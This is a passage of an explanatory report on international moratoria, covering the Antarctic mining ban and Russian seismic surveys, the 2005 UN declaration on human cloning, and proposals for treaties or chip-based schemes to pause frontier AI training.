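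A similar ratification rule has kept the comprehensive test ban out of force. In Antarctica, the rule blocked a treaty that would have opened the continent to mining, and the members still had only their voluntary moratorium.

Australia and France then pushed for a treaty to protect the whole Antarctic environment. In 1990 the US Congress barred American firms from Antarctic mining and endorsed a permanent ban, while the executive branch pressed other governments to keep the option of mining later.

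### Whether the ban expires

The *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), often called the Madrid Protocol, entered into force on 14 January 1998. Article 2 designates Antarctica "a natural reserve, devoted to peace and science". Article 7 reads in full, "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." Article 24 rules out reservations, so no state can join while exempting itself from the ban, the way Iceland exempted itself from the whaling moratorium when it rejoined the International Whaling Commission.

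Article 7 has no end date. The mistaken belief that it lapses after fifty years comes from Article 25, which sets out how the parties can change the Protocol. Most of that power belongs to the Consultative Parties, the states entitled to take part in decisions under the Antarctic Treaty. The 29 Consultative Parties are the twelve original signatories and seventeen other states that do substantial research on the continent.

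The Consultative Parties can amend the Protocol at any time if they are unanimous. From January 2048, fifty years after it took effect, any one of them may also ask for a conference to review how the Protocol is working, which would open a second way to amend it. If none does, the ban continues.

A review conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of the parties, including three-quarters of the states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. The amendment takes effect only when three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties have ratified it, including every one of the 1991 group. There are 29 Consultative Parties, so at least 22 must ratify, but getting the whole 1991 group to do so is harder. All twelve original signatories were in that group, including Australia and France, so either country could again block a change by refusing to ratify it.

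Article 25 further protects the mining ban, which "shall continue unless there is in force a binding legal regime" for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions. That regime must also safeguard the interests of both the states that have territorial claims and those that reject them. A conference therefore cannot just delete Article 7. It would have to revive the 1988 convention, which took about a decade to negotiate, or produce something like it.

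The Australian government says in the Australian Antarctic Division's *The Madrid Protocol* that the ban has no time limit. Tracey adds in *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* that people often misunderstand this. Australia is not neutral, but the protocol's text supports its account. Herzog and Parson call the ban a "fifty-year moratorium", which is closer to what some of the negotiators wanted than to what they signed.

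### The walk-out clause

The United States asked for a way to leave the Protocol, and Article 25 provides a narrow one. If a review conference adopts an amendment to the mining ban and the amendment has not entered into force three years later, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later.

The three years run from the date the conference adopts the amendment, so a proposal that fails to win the required majority gives no state a right to leave. This contradicts Herzog and Parson, who think a state can escape simply by proposing a mining regime that the others reject. More than a quarter of the 1991 group can block this way out by voting no.

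The withdrawal clause weakens a lone objector. If nearly every state voted for a mining regime but one state from the 1991 group refused to ratify it, the regime would never take effect. After three years, however, the majority could give notice that they were leaving the Protocol, and two years later they could leave and mine without the regime. Even if a conference adopted an amendment in 2048, the first notices could come only in 2051 and the first departures in 2053.

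Unlike the two nuclear test bans, the Protocol has no "supreme interests" exit. ASOC's *Introducing the Protocol* concludes that any change in 2048 is very unlikely, and the voting rules support this conclusion because, as with whaling, the halt continues unless a large majority agrees to change it. The rules cannot prevent a government from ignoring them, and much would then depend on whether others noticed.

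### Inspecting a continent

A working mine would be hard to hide. It would need a landing place, fuel, heavy machinery, housing, and ships to carry the product away. Antarctica has no industry, so any new structure would stand out in satellite images. A mine also has to run for years to repay its cost. Other governments would probably have months or years to respond before it produced anything.

The 1959 treaty also gives every Consultative Party the right to send observers, and Article 14 of the Protocol lets them check compliance with its environmental rules. Countries must give observers access to all parts of their stations, installations and equipment, and to the records that the Protocol requires them to keep. The observers' reports go to the inspected country for comment, then to the other parties and finally to the public. These inspections do not need a vote, whereas the executive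 council of the test-ban organisation would have to vote to authorise one.

In January 2026 the United States inspected sites including stations run by Australia, China and India, according to the closing text of that year's treaty meeting in Hiroshima ("The World and Japan" Database, 2026). Research stations probably hold few secrets that would help a visitor in a war, so the transparency-security trade-off is mild. This helps explain why states accepted inspections in Antarctica that the Soviet Union refused at home.

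The inspectors are much less useful at sea. They can board ships only when the ships are loading or unloading in Antarctica, while a survey vessel can work offshore for a whole season. The treaty requires members to give advance notice of their expeditions, but the head of its secretariat told reporters in 2025 that this was voluntary in practice. The Hiroshima meeting asked governments to "redouble efforts" to use their shared database, which suggests that many had not been filling it in.

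### Research or prospecting

Surveying is also hard to classify. In a marine seismic survey, a ship fires pulses of compressed air into the water and records the echoes from rock layers below the seabed. Geologists use the resulting map to work out how the continent formed, and an oil company can use it to decide where to drill. Article 7 permits surveys for scientific research and prohibits them for oil exploration, but it does not define scientific research.

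Scientific research could be distinguished from prospecting by its purpose, but that test is as hard to apply here as in the proposals on climate engineering. Openness may be a better test, because outsiders can check whether a crew has published its data more easily than they can judge its intentions. The 1959 treaty requires scientists to make their Antarctic observations freely available, while a prospector gains most by keeping the results private.

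Both tests matter in the dispute over the *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*, a Russian ship that has surveyed the Southern Ocean almost every year since the ban took effect. It belongs to a subsidiary of Rosgeo, Russia's state mineral exploration company. *The Empire strikes ice* (2025), published by Daily Maverick, a South African news site that has investigated the ship since 2021, reports that Rosgeo's oil and gas surveys have covered 4.5 million square kilometres. Russia says the surveys are legitimate science.

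The company's own documents make that hard to believe fully. Daily Maverick's *Drunk Bond villain, no passport?* (2026) found nearly twenty references in the company's expedition diaries to the oil, gas or mineral potential of the sea off Marie Byrd Land, the only part of Antarctica that no state claims. At a meeting in St Petersburg in 2019, staff said that season's expedition aimed to assess the mineral resources of Antarctica and its surrounding seas. A ban on "any activity relating to mineral resources" seems to cover surveys whose stated aim is to find out how much oil there is, although a geologist could reply that estimating resources is a normal part of describing a region's geology.

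The company has also become less open about the ship's movements. It stopped reporting them after protests in Cape Town, where the ship used to call. In February 2023 the ship's tracking signal showed it heading for Estonia while it was sailing to Antarctica. The United States did not impose sanctions on the ship until a year later, so sanctions cannot explain that first false signal, though the protests might.

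The latest evidence comes from Russia, which disclosed in a report to the Hiroshima meeting in May 2026 that the *Karpinsky* had carried out seismic work in the 2024–25 season in the Bellingshausen Sea and between the Amundsen and Ross seas, off the unclaimed coast. The ship's signal had placed it in the Baltic region throughout that season. The Estonian navy had told Daily Maverick that, by its surveillance data, the ship had not left Russian waters since May 2024, which contradicts the Russian report. According to *Hold my vodka* (Walters, 2026), after reporters asked about this, the ship's reported position moved at 97 knots, far faster than any survey ship can travel.

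Much of this account rests on one outlet's work, although the Russian government itself reported that the survey took place. The tracking records do not show what the crew was looking for, but they do show that a large ship could survey a remote coast for a season without other governments publicly noticing. The survey became public a year or more later, when Russia disclosed it.

### Why nobody has gone to arbitration

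Barnes complained in 2023 that all the treaty governments knew Russia was violating the ban and had done nothing. Later that year 29 states, including Russia, reaffirmed the ban. Russia gave up little by doing so, since it has never admitted to breaking the ban. Klaus Dodds, a specialist in polar geopolitics, then advised a British parliamentary inquiry that the United Kingdom and its allies should ask Russia for more information about the ship's voyages. In February 2026 Jim Risch, who chairs the US Senate's foreign relations committee, accused Russia of violating the treaty. allAfrica's *US Senate Chair* reports that the Trump administration seemed unsure whether the alleged breach was of the 1959 treaty or the Protocol.

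Collective action within the treaty system is unlikely because its meetings decide by unanimity, so Russia can block any decision. At the Hiroshima meeting, Russia and China blocked special protection for emperor penguins despite the support of an overwhelming majority, according to Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*.

Under Articles 18 to 20 of the Protocol, any party can ask another for consultations about the mining ban. If they have not agreed on a way to settle the dispute within twelve months, either can take it to the International Court of Justice, if both have chosen that court, or otherwise to a panel of three arbitrators, whose decision is final and binding. The arbitrators may not rule on territorial claims, but they could decide what counts as research, as the International Court of Justice did in Australia's whaling case against Japan.

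No government appears to have tried this with Russia. Some may fear losing, since a ruling in Russia's favour would make the surveys lawful. Others may want to keep Russia inside a system that also restrains its territorial ambitions, or may not want arbitrators to examine their own geological programmes. Since at least 2021, the obstacle has been governments' unwillingness to act, more than any lack of evidence or procedure.

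### Whether there is anything worth mining

Sceptics say the ban has lasted because countries give up nothing by keeping it, since nobody could mine Antarctica at a profit. Geologists have explored too little of the continent for anyone to estimate the cost of a mine there with confidence. Herzog and Parson write that early research suggests it may be rich in fossil fuels and precious metals, but even a large deposit can cost more to reach than it is worth.

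Arctic projects give some idea of what extraction in Antarctica would cost. Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, puts total investment in its Vostok Oil project in northern Siberia at 4 trillion roubles, or $47.3 billion, according to The Insider's *Investigation finds Western equipment still flowing to Rosneft’s Vostok Oil project*. Geologists found the fields in Soviet times, but exports began only in September 2026. Fakti.bg's *Russian scientists predict giant oil deposits beneath the Kara Sea* reports that Arctic fields start producing, on average, more than 35 years after their discovery. At that pace, an Antarctic field found in 2026 would start producing in 2061 or later. Greenland has a resident population and no general ban on mining, but it has only small gold and ruby mines, partly because it lacks roads and ports (UA.News' *Greenland parliament approves seabed mining moratorium*).

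The sceptics are right that no government has yet had to give up a profitable mine, but they go too far in concluding that governments thought the minerals worthless. The members spent a decade writing rules for mining, the United States insisted on a way out of the ban, and Russia has paid for surveys for more than 25 years. It is closer to the truth that any profit was distant and nobody knew who would get it, so each government could accept the ban without knowing how much, if anything, it was giving up. Private survey data would change that, which is one reason prospecting matters even if no mine follows. Lead times are also long, so a state hoping to extract oil in the middle of the century would have to start looking well before 2048.

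A rich discovery would give those who expected to benefit a stronger reason to oppose the ban. Governments may spend heavily to develop a large deposit. According to UNN's *Russia has launched its last major oil field*, the Russian state granted tax breaks worth 2.6 trillion roubles to develop Vostok Oil, which has reserves of about 51 billion barrels. Governments can also lose patience with common rules. In April 2025, with the international code for deep-sea mining still unfinished, President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up permits for mining the deep seabed. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes the new American route for companies to get permits to mine beyond any country's jurisdiction. However, the seabed has no mining ban like Article 7, so the American government had less to break with than a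 government that mined in Antarctica would.

Herzog and Parson suggest that a stronger rule than the Protocol's would not survive a valuable discovery. They may underrate how many governments would still want the ban. Finding oil beneath the Antarctic Peninsula would reopen the dispute between Britain, Argentina and Chile over who owns the territory, and states with no share would have good reason to vote against mining. A company that drilled there after its government had left the Protocol would still lack the secure title that firms wanted in the 1970s.

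Pressure on the ban would therefore probably appear first in its exception for scientific research. A government that had found a deposit could run denser surveys and then drill test wells, calling each step research, without seeking an amendment to the Protocol. It could not call commercial production research, but by then it would know roughly how much revenue the ban was costing it.

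## The United Nations declaration on human cloning

When governments began work on a cloning treaty in 2002, nobody had cloned a human being, just as nobody had mined Antarctica before mining was banned there. Delegates on both sides said that every government opposed the birth of cloned children, but they could not agree on a treaty. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Some governments that banned every kind of human cloning at home voted against it.

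### One technique, two uses

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. The Stanford law professor Greely (2020) explains their method, nuclear transfer, in *Human reproductive cloning*. The scientists removed the nucleus, which holds the DNA, from a sheep's egg and fused the egg with a body cell from another sheep. A jolt of electricity started the egg dividing like an ordinary embryo. They then placed it in a ewe's womb, and the lamb had the DNA of the sheep that supplied the body cell.

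A human embryo made this way has two possible uses. Reproductive cloning means placing it in a womb, where it might develop into a child with the same genes as the person who gave the cell. In therapeutic or research cloning, scientists grow the embryo for five or six days and then take its stem cells, which can turn into any tissue. They hoped that a patient's immune system would accept tissue grown from the patient's own cloned cells. Taking the stem cells destroys the embryo, so people who regard an embryo as a human life also object to this kind of cloning.

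Ten days after the announcement of Dolly's birth, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily while a bioethics commission studied the matter. According to Herzog and Parson, the biotechnology industry's trade association agreed at once, and several scientific societies adopted five-year moratoria. The commission called cloning a child morally unacceptable, but its members could not agree on the ethics, so they based that conclusion mainly on the health risks to the child. Those risks are a weak basis for a permanent ban because better technique can reduce them.

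In 1998, after the physicist Richard Seed said he would clone people before Congress could stop him, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that any such experiment needed its approval. Other would-be cloners followed him.

### A treaty both sides wanted

In August 2001 several researchers told the US National Academy of Sciences that they planned to clone human beings (McMahon, Radio Free Europe, 2001). France's health minister urged Italy to bar one of them, Severino Antinori, from practising medicine. That week France and Germany asked the General Assembly to begin work on a binding treaty. Their proposal covered only cloning for reproduction (UN News, *General Assembly committee to discuss proposed ban on human cloning*, 2001). The Assembly approved the first steps in December without a vote. At the first meeting, in February 2002, Germany argued that a binding global rule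 would prevent dishonest competition among researchers, according to a United Nations press release. Germany hoped to have the treaty by the end of 2003.

By the autumn of 2003 the negotiators had two rival drafts, which the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists with their sponsors. Costa Rica and 44 other states, including the United States, Italy and Spain, wanted a treaty against all human cloning. Belgium and 13 others, including China, Japan and the United Kingdom, wanted to ban reproductive cloning and let each state decide whether to ban, suspend or regulate other human cloning. Lorenzi reports in *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN* that 63 science academies wanted reproductive cloning banned and research cloning allowed.

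Belgium's draft would have left Costa Rica free to ban research cloning at home, but supporters of a total ban thought embryos in other countries deserved the same protection. The American delegate said that nobody should create a human life in order to destroy it for someone else's benefit. Nigeria's delegate expected the millions of embryos that researchers would need to come from developing countries. A narrow treaty might also have ended any chance of a wider one, just as the 1963 test ban reduced public pressure to stop underground testing.

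A total ban would also have been easier to enforce. Where laboratories may lawfully make cloned embryos, someone need only implant one to start an illegal pregnancy. Soviet whalers similarly hid illegal kills behind a legal hunt. But many governments valued the research that a total ban would have stopped, and they would not sign one.

In November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the question for two years. The motion passed 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions. France and Germany, which had asked for the treaty, voted for the delay. So did Belgium, whose delegate said a vote on either draft would be divisive, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting. The General Assembly cut the delay to one year. The two sides were no closer in November 2004, and the legal committee gave up on a treaty. It agreed to work instead on a declaration,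 starting from a text introduced by Italy.

### What the declaration says

Belgium tried to amend the draft declaration in February 2005. *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (United Nations, 2005) records that the committee accepted a new line in the preamble naming reproductive cloning as contrary to human dignity. The committee rejected a replacement for the central paragraph by 55 votes to 52. On 8 March the General Assembly adopted the declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

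The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) calls on states to ban human cloning in all its forms, "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", which condemns all cloning, or "to the extent that", which condemns only the forms incompatible with dignity and lets each government judge which those are. The United Kingdom feared the first reading and voted against the text. South Africa called the wording deliberately ambiguous and abstained, arguing that therapeutic cloning protects human life and so is consistent with the declaration.

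The declaration does not define cloning or dignity, and it sets up no body to monitor states. It has no end date or review, so it calls for a permanent ban, although governments may respond as they like. In the explanations of vote summarised by the United Nations, several opponents pointed out that the text was not binding. South Korea and Japan said it would not change their policies.

Votes on the declaration did not reliably reflect governments' views on cloning. Norway and Canada voted against it even though they prohibited both reproductive and therapeutic cloning. Norway voted no because the text lacked consensus. France, China and India also voted against it, though they condemned reproductive cloning. The 84 votes in favour came from 44 per cent of the UN's 191 members.

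The United Kingdom said a treaty was lost because some states would not let others permit research cloning. Costa Rica blamed the small group of states that rejected any reference to human life. The British complaint seems stronger, because Belgium's draft would have required less of its opponents and would not have made any government allow any cloning. But that complaint would not have persuaded anyone who believed that research cloning kills human beings.

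### National laws

The Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban*, written when no international agreement existed, cites UNESCO's finding that fewer than 30 states had outlawed attempts at reproductive cloning and more than 150 had no law against it. *Variations and voids* (2004), a survey of thirty countries, found that no two had identical rules. In 2020 Greely wrote that the laws had not changed substantially in two decades and that many countries had never banned human cloning.

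In 1998, before the UN took up the issue, the Council of Europe, a regional human rights organisation, adopted a protocol prohibiting human cloning. The protocol is a treaty that binds only the states that join it. UNESCO's bioethics committee reconsidered a worldwide treaty after a United Nations University report in 2007, but states have not adopted one.

The United States campaigned for a worldwide ban on all human cloning without passing one at home. The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning* (2015) reports that federal law restricted only funding. Seven states clearly banned cloning both for research and to produce children, while ten banned it to produce children but permitted it for research. The FDA still claimed authority over any attempt, and Herzog and Parson note that nobody had challenged the claim.

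### How anyone would find out

A cloned embryo is microscopic, and a fertility clinic has much of the equipment needed to make one. The pregnancy would look like any other. After the birth, the only way to prove cloning would be to compare the child's DNA with that of the person who supplied the cell. A match between a baby and an adult would be close to conclusive, because ordinary identical twins are the same age. But an investigator would need to know which adult to test and get samples from both the adult and the child, and the family would have strong reasons to refuse.

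Clonaid's case shows how little outsiders can do to check a cloning claim when a family or its doctors refuse tests. The Raëlians, a religious group who said that aliens had commanded them to clone people, founded Clonaid in 1997. After the FDA stopped work at its laboratory in West Virginia, Clonaid moved to the Bahamas. On 27 December 2002 it announced that a cloned girl called Eve had been born the day before, and by 2004 it claimed 14 cloned children. It refused independent tests, saying it wanted to protect the families' privacy. Few people believe the claims, but nobody can settle whether they are true without the tests.

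In March 2004, the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported that he had cloned human embryos and obtained stem cells from them. His fraud did not come to light until December 2005, even though he had published in a leading journal and had many competitors in his field.

The people most likely to reveal a cloned child are those who made it, because an ambitious scientist would want credit and would have to offer proof. The absence of any proven clone is therefore good evidence that nobody has succeeded and sought fame for it. It is much weaker evidence that no wealthy client has had a cloned child in secret. A government that learned of a birth could punish the people responsible, but it would be too late to prevent the breach.

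### Why nobody has cloned a child

Most announcements of plans to clone people came between 1997 and 2004, before the declaration, and none led to a proven birth. For years afterwards, cloned human embryos stopped growing after a few divisions. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs while working on the problem and did not report success with human embryos until 2013. The technical difficulty was enough to prevent a birth for the declaration's first eight years.

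Research cloning is a better test of the declaration's influence, because scientists wanted to do it, and the declaration does not appear to have stopped them. Japan had decided in 2004 to let researchers create cloned embryos under strict conditions, and said after the vote that it would go ahead. Mitalipov did his work in the United States, the most prominent supporter of a total ban.

The reason nobody has tried to produce a child by cloning since 2013 is less clear, but the poor success rates in animals are probably a large part of it. The team that made Dolly failed about 250 times before it succeeded, a rate of about 0.4 per cent. In January 2018 a Chinese group reported the first monkeys cloned by the same technique. About 80 cloned embryos had led to six pregnancies and two live births.

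If human cloning succeeded at the same rate as monkey cloning, one birth would take about forty embryos and three pregnancies, two of which would fail. The success rate might be lower, because the monkeys were cloned from fetal cells, according to Futurism's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies*, and most people who wanted a clone would want a copy of an adult. Researchers also feared that clones might be deformed or age prematurely. A doctor would have to find women willing to provide the eggs and carry the pregnancies, and would be responsible if a child was born ill.

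Demand for cloning has also weakened. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, and a year later he and James Thomson each did the same with human cells. These induced pluripotent stem cells carry the patient's own DNA and require no eggs or embryos, so they removed much of the medical case for research cloning. Gene editing then gave ambitious scientists a different way to become famous. He Jiankui's announcement of gene-edited babies in 2018 drew attention away from cloning, and his three-year prison sentence in China may have discouraged others. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that the reproductive start-up Origin Genomics was working on editing embryos in September 2026.

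Greely finds these explanations incomplete. Some parents still grieve for a lost child, some scientists would accept disgrace in the hope of later recognition, and some billionaires openly seek immortality. Many countries have no law to stop them. He would like to believe people have understood that a clone would never be an exact copy of anyone, but he doubts it.

The declaration may have helped a little by making the condemnation official. But governments had condemned reproductive cloning almost unanimously before the vote, and several that voted no, including Belgium and Spain, condemned it again that day. The restraint would probably have held without the declaration.

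### Companies and claims in 2026

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that John Schloendorn, the founder of a California start-up called R3 Bio, had been pitching the idea of "brainless clones" as a source of organs or even as new bodies for brain transplants. R3 had publicly described only a plan to grow monkey organs without a brain. It denied intending to create human clones, though its co-founder said the team "reserves the right to hold hypothetical futuristic discussions". The magazine found no evidence that R3 had cloned a person, or any animal larger than a rodent. José Cibelli, who was among the first to try to clone human embryos, told the magazine that the obstacles included the law, safety and the need for a woman willing to carry an abnormal fetus.

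In July the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, known for his efforts to avoid ageing, said that he had cloned himself. According to The Express Tribune's *Bryan Johnson claims he has 'cloned' himself using stem cells* (2026), he then explained that "baby Bryan" was a collection of induced pluripotent stem cells in a laboratory. Making these cells does not breach any ban on reproductive cloning, but his claim shows how loosely people use the word "cloned".

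### The dilemma of scope

Herzog and Parson use cloning to illustrate the difficulty of drafting a moratorium on a fast-changing technology. Broad wording blocks valuable research, as the 1998 Senate bill to ban all use of nuclear transfer in human embryos would have done. If the wording is narrow, the moratorium soon fails to cover new techniques and, in their view, becomes a symbolic commitment that still takes up researchers' time.

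The American moratoria of 1997 were narrow because they named nuclear transfer. Scientists can now grow models of human embryos from stem cells without that technique. Nobody has reported growing such a model into a child, but a rule that mentioned only nuclear transfer would not cover doing so. A rule against producing a child with the same genes as another person, by whatever method, would stay effective longer and still allow most research.

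Costa Rica's draft had the opposite difficulty. Because it covered all human cloning, it had to state that scientists could still copy DNA molecules and use cloning techniques on nonhuman material. The final declaration avoided the choice with wording that each side could interpret in its own way. That wording won a majority but imposed no definite obligation on anyone.

Even a rule based on results would be hard to apply to R3's reported idea of growing a body without most of its brain in a womb, to supply organs. Negotiators had argued over children and embryos a few days old, and such a body is neither. A law against implanting a cloned embryo would cover it, but a law against cloning "to produce children" might leave a court to decide whether the result was a child.

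Herzog and Parson predicted in 2016 that the calm over cloning would not last. They expected conflict to grow if research made clones healthier, weakening the official reason for the moratoria, or if a new capability provoked stronger moral objections. A decade later, no one has shown that human cloning is safe, and researchers have found other sources of stem cells. Brainless bodies are the kind of capability they had in mind, but so far there are only reports of a pitch.

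## Proposed agreements to pause frontier AI

No governments have agreed to pause AI training, so the terms of a pause exist only in letters, articles and drafts. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the best model from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, for at least six months. The companies went on to train stronger models. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that participants in a later debate could not agree what a pause was, whether it was possible or whether it would help. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement against developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. In June 2026 OpenAI's rival Anthropic called for the major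 laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) questions the timing, because Anthropic had reportedly filed days earlier for a stock market listing at a valuation near $1 trillion. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that by November 2026 the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wanted an urgent pause, while President Trump opposed any rules that would "stifle" the technology.

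The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but it was not binding and did not define "more powerful". Later proposals mostly limit training compute (measured in FLOP) or chips, because outsiders can count those but cannot yet predict how powerful a model will be before it is trained.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

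In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long argued that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, published a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test a system for that, the rules instead limit the size of training runs and count any unauthorised run over the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence.

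| Total FLOP in the run | First training of a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Allowed | Allowed |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

The stricter rule on further training deals with existing models. Developers have released many of these for anyone to download, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could limit how much anyone improves them.

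Before a training run that needs approval, the developer would show inspectors its code and training data and estimate how many FLOP the run would use. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. An international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, could ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if the model's abilities looked worrying.

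Enforcing these limits would require knowing where the chips are. The draft would therefore require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be kept in a declared building that inspectors could enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Governments would have 120 days to find these groups, move them and submit a register, which they would then update at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

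Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that speed they would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, and in practice longer, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Training a banned model from scratch outside the declared buildings would therefore be very slow. The rule does less to enforce the limit on further training, because the same 16 chips could pass 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks.

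The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify, because developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty starts would take about 10²² a little over four years later, and nobody would have to report the run. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers.

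An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would oversee the agency and decide by consensus. In an emergency, the agency's director could change the FLOP limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Both powers would have to agree to relax the treaty, and the halt would otherwise continue by default, as the whaling moratorium does. Other states would have little say, but the treaty could take effect without them, whereas the 1996 test ban cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it.

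States outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. If one of them worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. A member that did not want to take part would still have to let the others act.

The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty, so they propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Governments' closest equivalent to that first stage is the AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026. It has no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's development, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington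 and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

### The hardwired pause

A proposal from October 2026 would build the restriction into the chips. Nautilus reports that more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on this "hardwired pause". Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, who helped write the plan, describe it in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (2026), which Mint carried in English.

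Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. One kind of inference-only chip has a particular model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, built into its circuits, so it can't be used to train another model. Other designs would restrict the operations required for training. Chips built for a single model already exist, but few buyers want them because developers replace their best models so often. During a pause those models would stay current, making the chips a better investment.

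Eichengreen and colleagues think this is feasible because so few companies supply the chip industry. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument for stopping production of AI chips altogether. That would be easier to check than a hardwired pause, since AI chips differ noticeably from phone chips. Under a hardwired pause, factories would keep making AI chips, and inspectors would have to confirm that none could train a frontier model.

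Data centres already contain many chips that can train frontier AI. Operators would phase these out as the new hardwired chips became available. Until then, inspectors would have to register nearly all the older chips and check that nobody was training on them. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) judges it considerably easier to track new chips than those already sold. The hardwired pause relies mainly on tracking new chips, but it would also require tracking existing ones. Scher and colleagues would not accept controls on new chips alone, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if their share of the total shrinks.

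The plan could last its full ten years only if both the United States and China joined. Holliday told Nautilus that the paper considers only a case in which both countries want to pause, provided each can be sure the other is doing so. The article allows for "a decade or more", depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. It also suggests scientific preserves under international control, where researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared work open to inspection. One acknowledged drawback is that companies whose models won approval could become monopolists unless governments regulated them.

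The two proposals target training runs of very different sizes. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model in the autumn of 2026, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If each chip had matched an H100 running at full speed, four months of training would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP. That is a thousand times MIRI's limit, which the same chips would pass in about three hours. Eichengreen and colleagues are mainly concerned with runs significantly larger than Astra's. This makes their task easier, but their plan would allow many runs that MIRI considers too dangerous.

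### Pausing only after a failed audit

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposes a treaty under which a developer that crossed a FLOP threshold would have to submit to audits of its model, information security and risk management. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to study and test models, would oversee the audits. The network could halt development if it found the risks unacceptable, but the treaty would not stop any training automatically.

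Scholefield and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Some proposals had a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train models. National and regional rules were looser. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order under President Biden required reports above 10²⁶. A low threshold does less harm in a conditional treaty than in a ban, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it can continue after an audit.

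The audit is the weak point. The UK's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Righetti, who argues that poor results on the tests are more informative than good ones. A model that cannot answer hard biology questions probably cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them may be no help either. He recommends trials whose results would persuade policymakers, such as comparing how far non-experts get with and without AI.

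The effect of the audit depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the institutes must show that a model is dangerous, development will continue whenever the evidence is unclear, as it usually is. Miotti and Wasil, who proposed the 10²¹ threshold, would require developers to show that their models are safe. With current tests, no developer could do so for a very capable model, so the audit would amount to a ban on such models.

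Companies could also run a conditional pause themselves. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work and notify its competitors, who would pause related work too. They would resume once the danger had been analysed and precautions were in place. This resembles the recombinant DNA pause of 1974, but AI companies have far more money at stake than those biologists did, and nobody could compel a company to take part.

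### A pause with a planned restart

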